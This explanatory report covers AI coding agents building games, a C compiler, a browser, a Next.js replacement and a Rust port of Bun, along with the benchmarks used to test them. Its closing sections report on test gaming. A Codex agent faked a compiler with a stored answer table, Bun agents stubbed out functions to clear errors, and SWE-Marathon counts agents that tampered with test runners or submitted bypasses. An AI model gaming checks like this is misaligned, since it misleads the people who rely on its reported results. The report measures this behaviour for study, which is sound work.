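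Chi and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they can see their work. They let agents take screenshots of the Godot editor and told them how to record video of the running game. With both kinds of feedback, GPT-5.4 solved 52.0% of tasks, up from 41.1%, a gain of about 36 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 28.8% to 34.8%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 53.8%, up from 50.1%.

Feedback helped in eight of the 11 combinations of model and scaffold tested with both tools. In the other three, scores fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Feedback also made GPT-5.4 up to 3.3 times as expensive to run. These results are better evidence for visual feedback than *GameCraft-Bench* provides, because in that benchmark GPT-5.5 came close to Opus 4.7 while taking a seventh as many screenshots.

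Agents can see an image and still misread it. In the runs with feedback, they solved 51.4% of the tasks about game logic but only 33.0% of those about 2D graphics. A common mistake was choosing the pictures of a character walking when the task called for the ones of it attacking.

*V-GameGym* (2025) tests much smaller programs. It has 2,219 examples in Pygame, a Python library for simple 2D games, and evaluates both the code and the visual result. The best of 70 models succeeded about 45% of the time, but those models date from September 2025 or earlier.

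*OpenGame* (2026) presents a system for building browser games and a benchmark, OpenGame-Bench. The benchmark separately scores whether a game builds and runs reliably, whether its visuals are coherent and usable, and whether it matches the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest visual score but did worse at matching the request, a weakness that someone watching a short clip would be unlikely to notice.

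Willison and Toumbourou both relied on later corrections, but a single-prompt test doesn't measure how well an agent handles them. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) includes this stage. In one part, it adds 19 to 27 defects to each of 50 working game levels and tests how well agents repair them.

### An evaluator that plays the game

By October 2026, *From Code to Playable Systems* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had introduced a benchmark that didn't depend on the agent's own demonstrations. It has 50 tasks across five game engines. The agent gets an empty project, artwork, a design document and one hour. The game it builds must report certain facts on request, such as how many charges the player has left. The evaluator sends real key presses and checks what changes. If the document says that a dash uses one charge, the number of charges should fall by one after a dash, and the evaluator checks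 that number against the picture, the game's log or a related value. The evaluator also tries to play the whole game from start to finish, and closes and reopens it to see whether progress was saved.

GPT-6 Astra scored 65.0 out of 90, compared with 41.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.3 for Claude Opus 5. Across all seven combinations of model and scaffold, nearly all the games compiled and opened, but the evaluator reached the ending in only 16% of runs. On average, the combinations earned about nine of the ten points for a project that builds and loads, but most earned less than half the points for gameplay.

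DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better under this method, scoring 34.2 out of 90 on the ten Godot games, ahead of Opus 5 at 21.4. The tasks differ from those in *GameCraft-Bench*, but the result suggests that its 2.15% score there was a poor measure of its ability to build games.

Dong and colleagues compare the agents with engineers who used coding agents to build the same games in 6 to 14 hours each. These reference versions averaged 87.3 out of 90. However, the team released a task only if its reference version scored at least 90 out of 100 overall, so the average shows that the tasks are possible but not how well an engineer would usually do.

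The shorter time limit explains little of the gap, because about nine in ten runs ended before the hour was up. Most agents stopped too soon, as they did in ProgramBench. No combination spent more than 13.3% of its steps playing or looking at its game. The team then instructed three models to list what the player must be able to do, play through the list, and test again after every repair. On 15 difficult games, their scores rose by 14.1 to 24.3 points on a 90-point scale. Toumbourou's agent had set up similar testing on its own when it wrote a bot to play all 12 stages.

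The choice of engine also affects the scores. Opus 5 scored 60.5 on the Unity games and 21.4 on the Godot games. Those were different sets of games, so the team also had agents build some of the same games in two engines. Unity or Unreal Engine did better than a simpler engine in five of six comparisons, probably because they catch more errors before the game runs, which helps an agent that rarely plays what it has made. A benchmark that uses only Godot may therefore rank models differently from one that uses Unity.

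### Working games and games that people prefer

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) added votes from human players in November 2026. Each of its 108 tasks is to build a browser game, usually in 3D, modelled on part of a popular commercial title. The agent gets a written specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words and some reference images, but no code or artwork. A typical build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours, depending on the model, and the longest used 2.13 billion tokens.

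The team scored each game in several ways. Functional tests checked the rules in the code. Another model looked at recordings of play and judged how clear the 3D world was and how well the game responded and guided the player. Finally, people played two games built from the same specification and voted for the better one, without knowing which model had made which.

To turn the votes into a score, Bai and colleagues gave each model *a* a strength β_a, chosen to fit the votes. The chance that people prefer its game to one by model *b* is:

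P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_a − β_b))

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of winning. A model's preference score in the table is its average chance of winning against the other three.

| Model | Functional tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
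| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 scored almost equally on the functional tests, but people much preferred Astra's games. The automatic score for 3D presentation reflected some of that difference. But people also preferred GLM-5.3 to Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on all three automatic measures. The presentation score was based on short, silent recordings, while the voters played the games. No Claude model took part, so the votes can't be used to test Willison's view that Opus 5.5 makes more enjoyable games than Astra.

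Bai and colleagues think the preferred models, both from OpenAI, did better because they tested the running game, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 relied on checks of the code alone. Their counts only partly support this. Such checks made up about 63% of debugging commands for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, compared with about 10% for the OpenAI models. But live browser tests also made up a larger share for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, at 17% and 21%, than for the OpenAI models, at 8% and 11%. The OpenAI models mostly built the whole project and ran its tests. The two OpenAI models also share a developer and a scaffold, and either could explain the result.

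The weakest part of the games was usually the controls. In 86% of them, the automatic judge gave higher marks for menus, prompts and changes of stage than for how clearly the game responded to the player's input. The two scales may not be equally strict, but the pattern held for all four models. It is also plausible, because a menu resembles an ordinary web page, while a sword fight needs the camera, the animation and the timing of each hit to work together. Turn-based card games and a spot-the-difference puzzle need much less of this coordination, so a model's success with them is weak evidence that it could make a good action game.

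## Very large programs written by groups of agents

A single agent working for a few hours built most of the games described so far. During 2026, several companies instead used many agents, or hundreds of sessions, on one codebase. The best-known results are a C compiler, a web browser, a replacement for the web framework Next.js, and a translation of the JavaScript tool Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. At least three of these projects relied heavily on existing human work, such as a large test suite, a finished program to compare against, or the complete source code.

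The figures below come from the people who ran the projects, in Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Steve Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* and Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Carlini and Sumner work at Anthropic, which sells the model they used. Lin works at Cursor, which sells a coding agent, and Faulkner works at Cloudflare, which sells hosting for the kind of website his project builds.

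| | C compiler | Browser (FastRender) | Next.js replacement (vinext) | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 94% of the Next.js 16 programming interface | 535,496 lines of Zig, replaced by Rust |
| Time | Two weeks | Weeks | Under a week | 11 days |
| Model use | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens | About $1,100 | About $165,000 |
| Agents | 16 | Hundreds at once | Over 800 sessions | About 64 at the peak |
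| Human part | One researcher built the tests and scaffold | Cursor designed the agents' roles | One engineering manager planned and corrected the work | One engineer supervised about 50 workflows |
| Main check | Compiler test suites and an existing compiler | A judge agent | Over 1,700 tests and 380 browser tests, some taken from Next.js | Bun's own suite of about 60,000 tests |

### Sixteen agents in one repository

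A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini asked a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library.

Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the code. The shared copy was in a git repository, which records every change and can merge changes made separately. No agent was in charge, and the agents communicated only through files in the repository. A session went as follows:

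1. The agent chooses a task, usually the most obvious next one, and claims it by adding a small text file to a folder of current tasks.
2. If two agents claim the same task, git accepts the first claim and the second agent has to choose something else.
3. The agent writes and tests the code in its own copy.
4. It merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
5. A script starts a new session, which knows about earlier work only from the code and notes in the repository.

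Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent but that the agents could resolve them. Claiming tasks kept two agents from doing the same job, but one agent's change could still break another's, and only tests could catch that. Carlini says he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added a system that automatically tested each change, with stricter rules for accepting it.

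The agents also had a quick test option that ran 1% or 10% of the suite, because left alone they would spend hours running tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when a test that used to pass began to fail. Different agents got different samples, and Carlini says that together these covered every test. But if the samples were independent, 16 samples of 10% would miss about 19% of the tests at any one time (0.9¹⁶), so the team would still have needed full runs.

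### When every agent meets the same fault

Splitting the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a small open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

The Linux kernel had no such natural divisions. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes, so the team made little more progress than one agent would have.

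Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in those files. If it failed, the agent switched some of them back to GCC and tried again. If one of 64 files caused the failure, halving the suspects each time would find it in six rounds. Because each agent had a different random set of files, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs.

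This method needs a finished compiler that already handles the whole kernel. A team of agents writing a new kind of program would have no finished version to swap in, so a fault that blocked one agent could block them all. Carlini, not an agent, also worked out how to get the agents making progress again.

He gave some agents permanent roles. One merged duplicated code, two worked on making the compiler and the programs it produced faster, one reviewed the design as an experienced Rust programmer would, and another wrote documentation.

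### What the C compiler could do

The finished compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL, the video converter FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Passing such suites is not enough to show that a compiler is useful. When Carlini tried the same project with earlier models, Opus 4.5's compiler could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

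InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies the claim in its title, and Carlini lists several of the compiler's limitations. On the x86 processors in most PCs, Linux starts booting in an old 16-bit mode. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of code for this stage, exceeding Linux's 32-kilobyte limit, so it calls GCC to compile that code instead. The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video.

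According to ZenML, a submission to *SWE-Marathon*'s C compiler task earns no credit if it calls GCC. Carlini's compiler would break that rule on x86, where it calls GCC for only one stage, as he disclosed. It doesn't use GCC for ARM or RISC-V, the other two processor families it handles.

The programs it produces also run slowly. Even with all optimisations on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. This matters because people may run a program millions of times after compiling it once.

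Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks such projects automate implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. Carlini rates the code as reasonable but well below an expert's. He tried hard to remove the remaining limitations, but fixes kept breaking other features. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

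### Planners, workers and a judge at Cursor

Cursor's browser project used far more agents than Carlini's project. According to Plushcap's summary of *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor first let its agents coordinate themselves through a shared file system, but this created bottlenecks, and the agents avoided risky work. A system that works for a small team may well fail for a large one, because 16 agents form 120 pairs that can interfere with each other and 300 agents form 44,850.

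Cursor then divided the agents into roles. Planners studied the project and created tasks, sub-planners divided these tasks further, and workers carried them out without needing to consider the rest of the program. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete. According to Plushcap's summary, a later Cursor post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that a single agent had failed to build the browser because the task overwhelmed it, and that the new system ran thousands of agents in parallel.

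Willison tried the browser, FastRender, in January 2026. In notes that Conffab republished as *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), he reports that Google's home page looked mostly correct, but its buttons were styled wrongly, a huge plus sign floated near the search button, and the tab title was garbled. He had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and now thought that date might be three years too late.

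Some readers objected that "from scratch" overstated the achievement, because anyone building a browser can choose from many existing libraries. Willison had pointed out in his prediction that public conformance tests check whether browsers follow web standards. The share of these tests that FastRender passes would be a better measure than its million lines of code.

Cursor's project probably cost much more than the C compiler, given the trillions of tokens Lin reported. Even at $0.50 per million, the price of cached text in METR's card-game runs, one trillion tokens would cost $500,000, though Cursor may have paid a different price.

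### Rebuilding Next.js on top of Vite

Next.js is a framework for building websites with React, a library for making web pages interactive. Cloudflare wanted Next.js sites to run more easily on its servers, so Faulkner had Claude write a replacement called vinext. He made the first change on 13 February 2026, and by that evening vinext had basic working versions of both Next.js systems for matching web addresses to pages.

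Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude. He then gave the agents one task at a time, accepting code that passed the tests and sending back the errors when it failed. One agent reviewed each proposed change, and another dealt with the review comments. The work was more a long series of sessions directed by one person than many agents working at once.

Accounts of how much people directed the project differ widely. According to *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, told Forrester that no human hands had been on the keyboard, and ZenML calls the project completely hands-off. But Faulkner says that some changes were wrong, that he regularly had to correct the course, and that he made the decisions about architecture and priorities. Knecht's statement may be nearly true of typing code, but it is misleading about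 who ran the project.

Faulkner also writes that the team rebuilt Next.js "from scratch", but the post discloses what the team reused. Vite, an existing build tool, does much of the difficult work of preparing a site's code for the browser, and a Vite plugin adds support for a complex React feature. The team copied tests directly from Next.js. Faulkner thinks that the project succeeded because it had good documentation, an extensive test suite, Vite and a capable model, and that it would not have gone nearly as well if any one of them had been missing.

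Vinext covers 94% of the Next.js programming interface, but a site works only if vinext supports every feature it uses, so the share of Next.js sites that work may not be 94%. At launch, vinext could not generate static pages in advance, which some sites depend on. In a test on one site with 33 routes, vinext built the site 1.6 to 4.4 times as fast as Next.js, depending on the version of Vite, and the files it sent to the browser were 56% to 57% smaller. The speed comparison did not cover serving the site to visitors.

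A US government beta site was already using vinext, but Faulkner called the software experimental and advised caution. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* criticizes the announcement for not giving this warning until midway through.

In April, Cloudflare (2026) released a beta of EmDash, a website publishing system that its agents had been working on for two months. Cloudflare describes the project as rebuilding WordPress but calls the result a "spiritual successor". A successor can differ from WordPress on purpose, so it's harder to judge how complete EmDash is.

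### How 64 agents ported Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and other tools. Its Zig code had many memory bugs, such as using memory after freeing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so Sumner decided to test whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could move the whole program to Rust.

Sumner began by talking with Claude for about three hours, which produced a guide to translating common Zig patterns. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the results for other agents to use. He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

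The first full run went wrong in about two minutes. One agent used a git command that set aside unfinished changes, another restored them, and a third discarded them. Sumner banned these commands. Carlini had given every agent its own copy of the repository, but Bun's was too large for that, so Sumner divided the agents among four copies, with 16 in each.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers were told to assume the code was wrong. In the example Sumner gives, the reviewer saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and found that the new code compiled without errors but would free the same memory twice.

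The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation stage at about two days, but nothing worked yet. After the agents had reorganised the code into smaller packages, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, according to Sumner. (The Pragmatic Engineer gives 1,600, apparently by mistake.) The system ran the compiler once for each package, saved the errors and divided them among the agents by file, so the agents didn't all try to fix the first one.

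Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Others left long comments to justify odd workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says both problems stopped within hours.

The agents then repaired failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

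Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. In July, Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release, along with the names of 563 Rust files. This is some outside evidence that Anthropic was distributing the port, but it doesn't show how reliable the port is.

### The argument over Bun's tests

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, wrote the best-known criticism, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He asks why anyone should trust a test suite to catch mistakes in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had failed to catch so many bugs in the Zig version.

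The code was "unreviewed" only in the sense that no person read all of it. In a post published a day earlier, Sumner wrote that two agents reviewed every line and that he read much of the code alongside the original. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port on similar grounds, citing its guides, trial run and repeated checks.

But Kelley is right about the limits of the tests. Passing them shows that the port matches the old program only in the behavior they cover. Elsewhere, the port can keep an old bug or add a new one. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the Zig code updated a list inside a check that always runs. The equivalent Rust check runs only in the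 developers' debug version, so the code worked there, but the version that users received skipped the update.

Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Bun also became 2% to 5% faster. Sumner attributes this to an optimisation that works across programming languages, but Kelley replies that Zig had always supported it.

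Kelley makes a similar argument about the size of the program, and this one can be checked against Sumner's figures. The initial rewrite accounts for 6.8 of the 18 megabytes cut from the Linux version and 3.8 of the 18 cut from the Windows version, so most of the reduction came from later work, as Kelley says. He also notes that Sumner doesn't say how long the Rust version takes to compile.

A commenter in the Ziggit forum thread on Kelley's post argues that $165,000 is not the full price of a rewrite, because a normal one would have produced code written the way Rust programmers usually write. Sumner kept the structure of the Zig code so that his team could still understand it. About 27,000 of the 780,000 lines are in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust leaves some memory checks to the programmer. He expects that number to fall, but some blocks will remain because Bun uses libraries written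 in C and C++. The $165,000 also excludes Sumner's own time and the work since the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review.

### Porting under test conditions

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) measures how well models port programs without an engineer's supervision. Version 1.0 has 40 source programs. Thirty are open-source command-line programs in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, and the agent must translate each into the other four languages, for a total of 120 tasks. The other ten are business programs that the agent must translate from COBOL, an old language still common in banking, into Java.

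The agent gets the source code and instructions but no internet access. It submits a program and the instructions for building it, and the scorers run hidden tests, roughly 100 to 400 for each command-line task. The score is the average share of tests passed. These are selected results from 29 October 2026:

| Model | Tests passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | $46.40 | 3 h 20 min |
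| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.17% | $57.82 | 2 h 12 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.74% | $44.36 | 59 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.12% | $6.51 | 1 h 36 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.06% | $112.10 | 1 h 49 min |

Vals AI has since replaced this version with 1.1, which uses a different scaffold and revised tests, so new scores may not be comparable with old ones. One paragraph on the old version's page still says GPT-6 Astra leads, but it is third in the table.

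Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for the Bun port. On the command-line programs alone, the released model passed 60.1% of the hidden tests and translated six of the 120 programs completely. Vals AI says it was the only model to complete any, though that comment may predate the newest results in the table. The finished Bun port passed every test, while the same model family's translations of the command-line programs, which are probably much smaller, usually failed some.

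The working conditions probably explain much of this difference. Bun's agents could see all the tests, while Code Migration, like ProgramBench, hides its tests. The Bun port also cost about 1,500 times as much as Fable 5's average task on Code Migration, and Sumner changed the instructions whenever the agents went wrong. His "100% of the test suite" was the condition for finishing the job, whereas the Code Migration score estimates how well a program works on inputs the agent hasn't tested. If someone wrote a few hundred new tests from the Zig version and ran them on the first merged Rust version, the result would be easier to compare with Vals AI's.

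### Why the source code changes the task

Existing source code makes a large project easier to divide. Each of Bun's 1,448 Zig files could become a separate job, and reviewers could compare each translation with its original. The C compiler's agents, who had no source code to translate, generated about 1,400 tokens for each line of the finished program, compared with about 680 for each line added by the Bun port. The comparison is rough because the models, languages and methods differ, but it fits the idea that translation involves fewer false starts.

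An agent can also translate code that handles a rare error without understanding why it is there. The main danger in a port is a small difference in meaning between the two languages, as with the check that disappeared in Bun's port, rather than a missing feature or a poor overall design. A successful port is therefore weak evidence that the same agents could have designed the program, or rebuilt it from its behaviour as ProgramBench requires.

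Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer Willison quotes, concluded from the port that Bun could probably move to any language in a week or two. Code Migration gives some support to the idea that the choice of language matters little. Across all the models, the average share of tests passed varied only from 21.9% for translations into Rust to 23.1% for Java. But Bun had an unusual advantage because its tests are in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. Many programs have tests in the same language as the code, often calling its internal functions directly. Porting those programs would mean translating the tests too, and a mistake in the translated tests could hide a mistake in the program.

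## Checking whether a program was remembered or faked

A program can pass sound tests and still give a false impression of what the agent can do. The model may have recalled the original program from its training data, or the agent may have passed the tests without building what they were meant to check. Hidden tests help with the second problem but not the first, because a recalled program passes them as easily as one the agent worked out itself.

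### MirrorCode's memorisation screen

MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs, so Epoch AI thinks models have probably seen the original code in training. It screened the targets for signs of memorisation. The agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but says it can't rule out that it contributed. Rein and his co-authors acknowledge that scores may be inflated, though they expect the abilities MirrorCode measures to carry over to a codebase no model has seen.

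As far as the screen can detect, recall was neither necessary for success nor enough to guarantee it, but this doesn't show how much recall helped. Suppose, as an invented example, that the screen had flagged ten of the 25 programs and a model solved eight of those and six of the other 15, which would match Claude Opus 4.7's overall score of 56%. Both of Epoch AI's observations would hold, yet the model would have solved 80% of the flagged programs and 40% of the rest. Memory could explain the difference, or the flagged programs could be easier. To tell which, a reader would need the solve rates for flagged and unflagged programs of similar size.

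Researchers have usually looked for memorisation by measuring how much a model's output overlaps with the text of its training data. This can miss code that has been rewritten with new variable names and a different layout but still does exactly the same thing. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) study cases in which a model reproduces the logic of code it has seen but not the wording. They compare two versions of the open model Olmo-3-32B, only one of which was trained on the code in question. They give both versions the first line of a Python function, which contains its name and inputs, and measure how closely each result matches the original in wording and behaviour.

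If a version of a model that saw the program's code matches the program's behaviour more often than a version that didn't, memory is a likely reason, though the extra training may also have made the first version better at programming in general. Outside researchers can't run this comparison on Claude or GPT models unless the developer gives them a version that never saw the code.

### Remembered code and known behaviour

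A model that has memorised the source code of a calendar program can write it out again, while one that has only read the manual knows what the program should print but still has to write the code. MirrorCode and ProgramBench both give the agent the documentation, so already knowing the documented behaviour is a small advantage. Prior knowledge probably helps more with details the manual leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message, which the agent would otherwise have to discover by experiment.

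In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues tell the agent to work only from what it observes, even if it recognises the program. They also forbid it from downloading the source code or wrapping the original program in a thin layer of new code. A scorer can check whether the agent obeyed those two bans by reading its commands. But a model can't set aside what it learned in training, and the commands won't show whether a routine came from observation or memory.

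ProgramBench agents usually put their programs into far fewer files than the originals. This is good evidence that they didn't copy the code word for word, but they could still have reproduced the same logic in fewer files.

Changing the original program would be a stronger test. A researcher could take a well-known tool, alter a dozen of its rules, such as the default sorting order or how it rounds numbers, and update the manual to match. An agent that studies the altered program should reproduce the changes, while one that relies on memory will tend to reproduce the original behaviour. The same method would work for a card game if the researcher changed what some cards do.

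A reader who commented on Epoch AI's June newsletter raised a different objection: most of MirrorCode's targets have little overall architecture and are collections of standard functions with many examples in the training data. If so, a model could rebuild a program it had never seen because it already knew all the parts. Human programmers also reuse familiar parts, so this would not make the result false, but the result would be weaker evidence of how agents handle software with an unusual design.

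### Private programs and rare languages

Keeping three MirrorCode targets private stops future models from training on the tests for those programs or on solutions that other people publish. But if the private targets are open-source like the others, their source code could still be in the training data.

The leaderboard's two private programs are also too few for a useful comparison. They make up four of the 30 tasks and 12 of the 90 attempts. A model that can reliably rebuild half of all such programs and none of the rest would still have about a one in four chance of failing on both private ones.

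The leaderboard's use of Ada makes word-for-word recall less useful, because a model that remembers a program's Go source can't submit that text as Ada. The model can still remember how the original splits its input, which data structures it uses and in what order it checks for errors, and write the same design in Ada. The Bun port showed that agents can translate a large program between languages.

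Comparing how far scores drop from Go to Ada across programs can help show whether models memorised the Go versions. If scores fell much further for programs flagged by the memorisation screen than for the rest, the models had probably been relying on remembered source text. A lower score in Ada would not prove memorisation on its own, because models have also had less practice with Ada.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

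Researchers can measure faking more directly than recall, because they control the tests that a faked program would have to pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The reference solutions, which pass all the tests, range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The agent receives a specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, and works until it passes as many of those tests as it can.

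Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. In a task to build a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may do all three in a single query. The measure is a simple subtraction:

Gap = visible-test pass rate − hidden-test pass rate

One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each command, and the part that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

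Zhao and colleagues call this measure the "reward hacking gap" and say that a gap of zero means no hacking. The name suggests more dishonesty than they found. They describe the database failure as a natural result of working through tests one feature at a time and report that deliberate exploits were rare. An imperfect program will usually have a gap even if it was built without cheating. If each feature works 95% of the time and a hidden test needs four of them, the program will pass about 81% of the hidden tests (0.95⁴), which gives a gap of 14 points. It is more accurate to treat the gap as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality, whatever the reason.

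Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler that Carlini's agents had built. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests, mostly among the 61 that contain invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that defined the same variable twice. According to Zhao and colleagues, the agents had developed the compiler against a suite that only checks valid programs. The agents had never worked on *SpecBench*, so they can't have been gaming its tests, and the 14.5-point gap reflects what their own tests left out.

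### How the gap grows with code size

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on both small and large tasks, but the gap was much wider on the large ones. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the main text, the figure is about 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also grows with size. "Code size" here means the length of the reference solution, so the trend can't be applied to the number of lines an agent wrote.

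To see what a 28-point rise would mean, assume a gap of 5 points at 1,000 lines. The straight line is then:

Gap = 5 + 28 × log₁₀(lines / 1,000)

| Lines in the reference solution | Gap in the example |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 33 points |
| 100,000 | 61 points |
| 1,000,000 | 89 points |

Each doubling of the code adds about 8.4 points to the gap between visible and hidden test scores. At that rate, the gap would reach 100 points at about 2.5 million lines. It can't grow any further, because a program can't do worse than pass every visible test and fail every hidden one. If the program passes only 97% of the visible tests, the limit is 97 points. The largest *SpecBench* task has only 110,000 lines, where the example gives a gap of 62 points, so the last row of the table is a guess.

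Even within that range, the line is a poor guide to any one project, because size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). No run on a task under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, although the example predicts 30 at 8,000 lines. On tasks above 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points. The assumed starting point may therefore be too high, or the gap may rise slowly at first and then faster.

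Size may not be the only cause of the trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand. Some of the trend may therefore come from having fewer tests per line. The programming language may also matter, since most of the short tasks use Python and the long ones use C or Go.

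More visible tests did not always help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks, and on the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, which the team attributes to conflicting demands on closely connected code. Better models generally had smaller gaps, but even the best had one.

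### A compiler that stored the answers

The clearest case of faking came from OpenAI's Codex on the C compiler task. The agent used the copy of GCC on its machine to find out what each visible test program should print, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it wrote looked up each program's source code in the table and produced a new program that only printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

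Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program that selected which versions to keep and improve, selected the fake one because it had a higher visible score, even though only the real compiler was worth developing further. Someone who runs several agents and keeps the version that passes the most visible tests could make the same mistake.

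Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings they widened it. An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, tested whether agents could correct the problem themselves. The agents tried to make code run faster or score better on optimisation problems, and they reviewed their work for signs of gaming after each apparent improvement. The share of tasks with only a false improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on code for graphics processors, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the optimisation problems. An agent's claim to have checked its work for cheating is therefore weak evidence that an improvement is real.

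### Attempted cheating in SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* checked the agents' actions as well as their scores for cheating. A language model read the record of all 1,300 attempts, including the agent's commands, the submitted files and the test results, and gave each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant that the agent had taken at least one step towards an exploit, such as looking for a solution file or drafting a way around the tests. A score of 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass.

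By this measure, agents tried some form of reward hacking in 179 attempts (13.8%) and submitted a bypass in 132 (10.2%). None of the 132 earned credit. The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Attempts | Some reward hacking | Bypass submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 57 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 200 | 55 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 10 | 1 |
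| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview account for 96 of the 132 bypasses, so the overall rate depends heavily on which models the team included. For the two Claude models alone, the figures would be 6.3% and 0.7%. The scaffold may also matter. Among GPT-5.5's sampled failures, reward hacking was the main cause in 57% of cases with the Terminus 2 scaffold and 24% with Codex.

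The agents took shortcuts such as interfering with the software that ran the tests, passing the work to an existing program and storing expected answers. These shortcuts used between 5% and 45% of the tokens of an honest attempt at the same task. All of them took place on the agent's own machine, so cutting off internet access would not have prevented them.

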